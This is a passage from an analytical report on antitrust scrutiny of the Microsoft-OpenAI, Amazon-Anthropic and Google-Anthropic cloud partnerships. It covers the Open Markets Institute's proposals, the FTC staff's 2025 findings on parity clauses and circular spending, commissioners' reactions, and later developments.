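The institute later acknowledged part of this difficulty. In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, von Thun and Hanley (2024) conceded that the precise nature of many deals "remains opaque" and that their exclusivity varied considerably. They wrote that OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively, while Amazon did not appear to have imposed a similar restriction on Anthropic. The institute usually treats these two deals as examples of the same strategy, despite this large difference.

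They were less cautious about the effects. They argued that OpenAI had "little, if any" incentive to compete hard with Microsoft while it relied on Microsoft for money and computing, and that Microsoft would be reluctant to build leading models of its own. Their evidence was that Microsoft had retired its voice assistant, Cortana, after launching an assistant based on OpenAI's technology. Companies often replace weak products with better ones, so this shows little about whether the partnership suppressed competition.

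The prediction that the partners would become harmless has not held up well. In its October 2025 *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act*, the institute itself described OpenAI and Anthropic as so powerful that their models had almost become infrastructure for other businesses. In August 2026, Ferguson said that competition among model developers already looked healthy, pointing to near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). He saw greater risks in chips, power and construction. The FTC's Republican chair is therefore closer to the institute on the scarcity of inputs than one might expect, but frequent releases do not show how the cloud providers treat developers in which they have no stake.

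### What the institute wanted to separate

The institute has described structural separation in several ways that would have different results. The 2023 report recommended that governments separate ownership and control of cloud computing from the largest platforms, regulate it as a utility, and reverse the platforms' AI investments and partnerships. Von Thun's article suggested separating ownership of cloud infrastructure from ownership of AI models.

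If Amazon had to sell its cloud business, the new company could still own AI models and a stake in Anthropic, and would have the same reasons to favour them. If a rule barred cloud providers from owning models, Amazon could keep its cloud but would have to give up its models and its stake in Anthropic. Even then, Anthropic could sign a contract to use only Amazon's cloud. With either kind of separation, the institute would therefore also need the partnerships to be reversed, as it requested, or some rule about contracts.

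The FTC could not order any of this through a 6(b) study. The report advised governments to use existing laws where possible, and the Clayton Act might allow the FTC to challenge a particular investment. Separating cloud from AI across the industry would probably take new legislation or a series of successful monopoly cases.

### The companies' first replies

Microsoft promised to give the FTC the information it needed. Rima Alaily, the company's vice president for competition, said that partnerships between "independent companies" such as Microsoft and OpenAI were promoting competition and speeding up innovation. Google said it hoped the study would "shine a bright light" on companies that were less open than Google and had a long history of locking in customers. Amazon and Anthropic declined to comment, and OpenAI did not immediately respond.

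Alaily's reply took for granted the independence that the FTC was trying to assess, but there is a serious argument behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic needed more money than most investors could provide, and without the cloud companies there might have been fewer strong rivals to Google's models. Morgan Stanley estimated that corporate investors supplied 90 percent of private funding for generative AI in 2023, up from an average of about 40 percent in earlier years. The institute can cite the same figure as proof of dependence. Which reading is right depends on what the developers would have done without these deals, including whether they could have borrowed the money or rented computing on ordinary terms.

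Google did not name the companies it meant, but the remark resembles its complaint in the cloud inquiry about Microsoft's software licences. The remark also let Google avoid discussing its own investment in Anthropic.

### The case restated to the White House

In March 2025 the Open Markets Institute sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy comments on a planned AI Action Plan. Its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) asked the FTC and the Justice Department to review AI partnerships under section 7 of the Clayton Act and block them if necessary. It also asked the government to regulate cloud computing as a utility, build public computing capacity for researchers and small companies, invest in open-source AI, and require developers to get permission before training on copyrighted work.

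The institute was more cautious about separation than it had been in 2023. It now proposed the sale of business lines such as cloud as one possible remedy after enforcers had found monopolistic conduct, which is closer to how American antitrust law normally works. However, it made a stronger claim about the partnerships. Von Thun and Hanley had written that the partnerships "can be" tantamount to de facto mergers, but the institute wrote in its submission, without qualification, that they act as such. It did not cite the findings on the partnerships that FTC staff had published two months earlier, or give a source for its claim that empirical research shows dominant companies are less innovative than start-ups.

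The institute adapted its case to a new administration by arguing that competition would strengthen national security and American leadership in AI, and by giving more attention to free speech. Its examples included Amazon's decision to stop hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. That example is relevant to the power of cloud providers but has little to do with whether they should own stakes in AI developers.

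The submission also urged the FTC to continue its investigations of dominant technology companies. The agency has continued to investigate Microsoft. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that the FTC sent legal demands for information to at least half a dozen companies in early 2026. The demands were part of an investigation opened in 2024, which also covers Microsoft's AI products.

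## What the FTC staff reported in January 2025

The FTC published its staff's findings on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. All five commissioners had voted to release them. The staff had read the contracts and the companies' internal documents, so they could answer some of the questions about control and dependence on which the Open Markets Institute could only speculate. They did not try to decide whether the partnerships had harmed competition.

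### The evidence

FTC staff relied on information the five companies supplied up to September 2024 and on public information up to January 2025. They did not collect evidence from rival AI developers or smaller cloud providers, which they acknowledged would be needed to judge the effect on competition. They wrote that their work was not a formal legal or economic analysis and took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

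Redactions in the published version hide many names and figures, and staff often attribute a contract term to "at least one" partnership, which could mean one, two or all three.

### Ownership and influence

All three partnerships gave the cloud provider a large financial interest in the developer. According to press reports the staff cited, Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits up to a cap of $92 billion. The press also reported that all three providers received part of their partner's revenue, including from customers who bought directly from the developer. Internal documents confirmed revenue sharing in more than one partnership. Some of the companies recognised that a provider might eventually buy its partner outright, though others were less enthusiastic about the idea.

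An investor can have influence without voting rights. At least one partnership let the provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Staff cautioned that the companies had used these rights to different extents and that some rights mattered more than others to a developer's daily work. The unredacted passages describe rights to be informed and heard, which fall well short of a veto.

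The partnerships also varied in exclusivity. Microsoft and OpenAI said publicly that Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. Staff reported no similar public commitment by Anthropic, which had deals with two competing providers. But more than one partnership restricted what the developer could offer to other cloud providers or companies.

Staff found a parity clause in at least one partnership. Developers sell access to their models directly, through a connection to their own servers called an API, and through a cloud provider's catalogue of models. The clause effectively required the developer to keep the models in its partner's catalogue as good as those it sold directly. If the developer finished a new model in March but the provider could not offer it until May, the developer would have to wait until May to sell it to anyone. It also couldn't win customers from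 the provider by reserving a substantially better model for direct sale. One provider wrote that it had sought parity on release dates, features, prices, marketing and the pay of sales staff.

Such a clause has an innocent purpose, since a provider that pays for a partnership does not want to sell outdated models. But it also weakens competition between the provider and the developer, which sell the same product, by restricting the developer.

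### Circular spending

All three developers' deals included promises to spend money on their investor's cloud. Staff took the amounts from public reports.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's cloud spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon-Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
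| Google-Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic came in two equal parts. At the time of the first, Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, or about $800 million a year. This was at least as much as Amazon had then agreed to invest. Anthropic's spending commitment to Google was about 18 percent larger than Google's total investment.

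The staff called this circular spending and thought it might help providers limit their losses. Suppose Amazon spends 70 cents to supply a dollar's worth of computing, a 30% margin that is in the middle of the range the institute cites. If it invests $4 billion in Anthropic and gets $4 billion back in sales, it ends up with $4 billion of Anthropic shares for the $2.8 billion it spends providing the service. Amazon saves less if Anthropic gets a large discount. One provider wrote that its risk was also limited because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

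One provider had said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract. But the documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one provider listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. A rival cloud company could not win those billions of dollars of business just by offering cheaper computing, because Anthropic had already promised to spend the money elsewhere.

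The figures do not show that the sales were a sham, because Anthropic needed enormous amounts of computing and would have had to buy it from someone. They also do not show how much more Anthropic spent with Amazon and Google than it would have if it had raised the same money from ordinary investors.

### What the partners gave each other

The developers got discounts on computing, some of them much larger than certain advertised discounts. Advertised discounts could already be large, since Google was publicly offering about 56 percent off some AI servers to customers who committed for three years. But the staff did not study the discounts that other large customers negotiated privately, so they could not tell whether the developers were getting special treatment. OpenAI also had exclusive use of a supercomputer that Microsoft built for it.

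More than one partnership gave the provider access to the developer's core technology, in some cases with the right to test or sell it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". At least one provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one provider's executives, by contrast, agreed that it made little sense to spend twice on generative AI. Their view lends some support to von Thun and Hanley's prediction that such deals would discourage providers from building leading models, although all three providers were building their own models.

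Partners passed on much of the knowledge through their employees. Under at least one partnership, employees of one company could spend most of their time working with the other, and one company called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one provider could see its partner's customer count and weekly revenue changes, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and at least one developer sought, or planned to seek, training data from its provider's products.

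The partners also worked together on chips. Anthropic has said publicly that it helps Amazon develop its Trainium chips, and more than one provider named chip development as part of its partnership. At least one provider wanted to keep a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips. This is probably the best argument for the partnerships on competition grounds, because a new AI chip needs a demanding customer before it can take business from Nvidia.

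The developers generally gained a place in their partners' cloud catalogues, which gave them access to large business customers. Some partners also used the developers' models in their own products. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine, and Amazon was reportedly planning to use Anthropic's Claude in its Alexa voice assistant.

### The three areas to watch

Section 5 of the staff's report discusses how these terms might affect competition. Nearly all of it is conditional, but some documents it quotes describe things that had already happened.

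**Access to computing and talent.** A provider that owns part of a developer also sells computing to that developer's rivals, and might be tempted to give them less. Exclusive contracts could also hurt smaller cloud companies by depriving them of the large customers they need to grow. The documents show a shortage of AI chips. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. A provider also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips and hoarding them. But the published text contains no example of a provider refusing a developer computing to protect its partner, and staff did not know whether start-ups' access had improved since 2023.

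There is less evidence on talent. Staff asked whether the partnerships might concentrate scarce AI engineers in a few companies, but their main examples were deals outside the three partnerships. Microsoft made one with Inflection, Google with Character.AI and Amazon with Adept, and in each the large company hired the start-up's chief executive.

Technology, as well as spending commitments and exclusivity, could keep a developer with one cloud provider. Amazon's software for programming its AI chips works only with those chips, which customers can use only through Amazon's cloud. To switch providers, a developer that had built its models around them would have to change its chips, code and cloud provider at once. Staff also listed egress fees as a possible switching cost. They cited OpenAI as an example of a slow move. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to transfer its services to Microsoft's cloud,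 and a change to its public code in December 2020 was labeled "move to azure". The label suggested that the work was still going on 17 months later, but a single label is weak evidence of how long the whole move took.

Staff did not know whether a developer could have got the money and computing without the other terms. If it could have, the commitments look more like a fair exchange for a good offer. If not, the concern about lock-in would remain despite the benefits to the developer.

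The evidence is strongest on sensitive information, because the documents show that it was already reaching the providers. One provider wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it, and one company mentioned the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. The model catalogues raise a wider problem, because a provider can see how much its customers use each model it hosts, including models from developers it has no stake in. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models. At least one provider compared the use of its own models with that of others and based business decisions on the results, much as supermarkets do with their own brands. The staff did not establish whether any provider used confidential information to take business from a partner.

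In a blog post published with the report, FTC staff raised questions for later work about how providers shared information among their cloud, investment and AI teams, and how providers might steer customers towards their own models.

### How others read the report

Lina Khan, the FTC's departing chair, drew the strongest conclusions. In the press release she said the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and reveal sensitive information in ways that undermine fair competition. Her "can" is a weaker hedge than the staff's "could". The staff had found that start-ups were going without chips, but not that the partnerships were the reason.

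In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication because the public deserved to know how the deals worked. He dissented from section 5, which he considered speculation, and told readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry or even about the partnerships themselves. He is right about the forecasts, but readers who skip the section will also miss the documents about hoarding and cloning, which are evidence regardless of the staff's speculation.

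Ferguson thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the large companies' dominance, and he wanted the FTC to make sure they did not blunt that challenge by controlling AI developers. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also dissented from section 5 but wrote that the report "leaves no doubt about the significant roles" of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI. She suggested that the agency might later ask whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech in consumer products. Ferguson and Holyoak joined each other's statements.

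In *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, a commentary for the Lexington Institute, a think tank, Steidler argued that the FTC had found nothing. He pointed to the staff's disclaimers and to signs of lively competition, including $178 billion of venture funding for American companies in 2024. The staff found no violation, but they weren't looking for one, and they did find a clause that stops a developer from releasing its own model first.

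Britain's competition authority had already closed its inquiries into Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google when the FTC report came out. In March 2025 the authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation either.

The Open Markets Institute does not appear to have published a response to the report, although it issued a press release when the study began. This is odd, because the parity clause and the spending commitments were better evidence for the institute's case than anything it could cite before.

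### The partnerships since the report

The sums have grown much larger. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computing, but pays only as the providers deliver the computing. The commitment to Amazon runs to April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), and Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic.

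Anthropic has therefore promised Amazon about six dollars for every dollar that Amazon has invested. In the 2023 deal the two amounts were equal, so Amazon's investment could have come straight back to it as spending. Most of the $110 billion will have to come from customers or other investors, so "circular spending" describes the relationship less well than it did then. Anthropic still depends on large suppliers, but three of them now compete for its work, including OpenAI's original partner.

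Anthropic also relies on cloud companies to reach customers. Their marketplaces brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The terms on which a developer sells through a provider's marketplace, including any parity clause, therefore matter far more than they did when the FTC staff read the contracts.

Owning shares in Anthropic has not given investors outright control. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Google has an option to buy $10 billion of shares and can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. The company may listen to an investor that can withhold that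 much money, even if the investor has no votes.

Microsoft's exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud provider has weakened. Days after the FTC report, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could get new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft first had the chance to provide it. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right of first refusal too, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Under the same agreement, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI's restructured business.

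### What the FTC did next

Lawyers disagreed about what the report would lead to. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) warned that the staff's disclaimers made the report a poor basis for a case, but expected the Republican commissioners to keep up the pressure on large technology companies. By August, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) was less sure that the report would matter, because the new administration was emphasizing AI innovation more.

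The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any of the three partnerships. Its investigation of Microsoft covers some of the same ground but did not result from the report. Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) shows that the investigation was under way by November 2024, after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners. According to Holmes, in *Microsoft's AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe*, officials asked Microsoft's rivals, which the staff's study had left out, about Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Bloomberg Government reported that by February 2026 the agency was examining whether Microsoft illegally monopolised large parts of the market for business computing.

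The FTC also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but those demands concerned safety incidents and harm to consumers, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.
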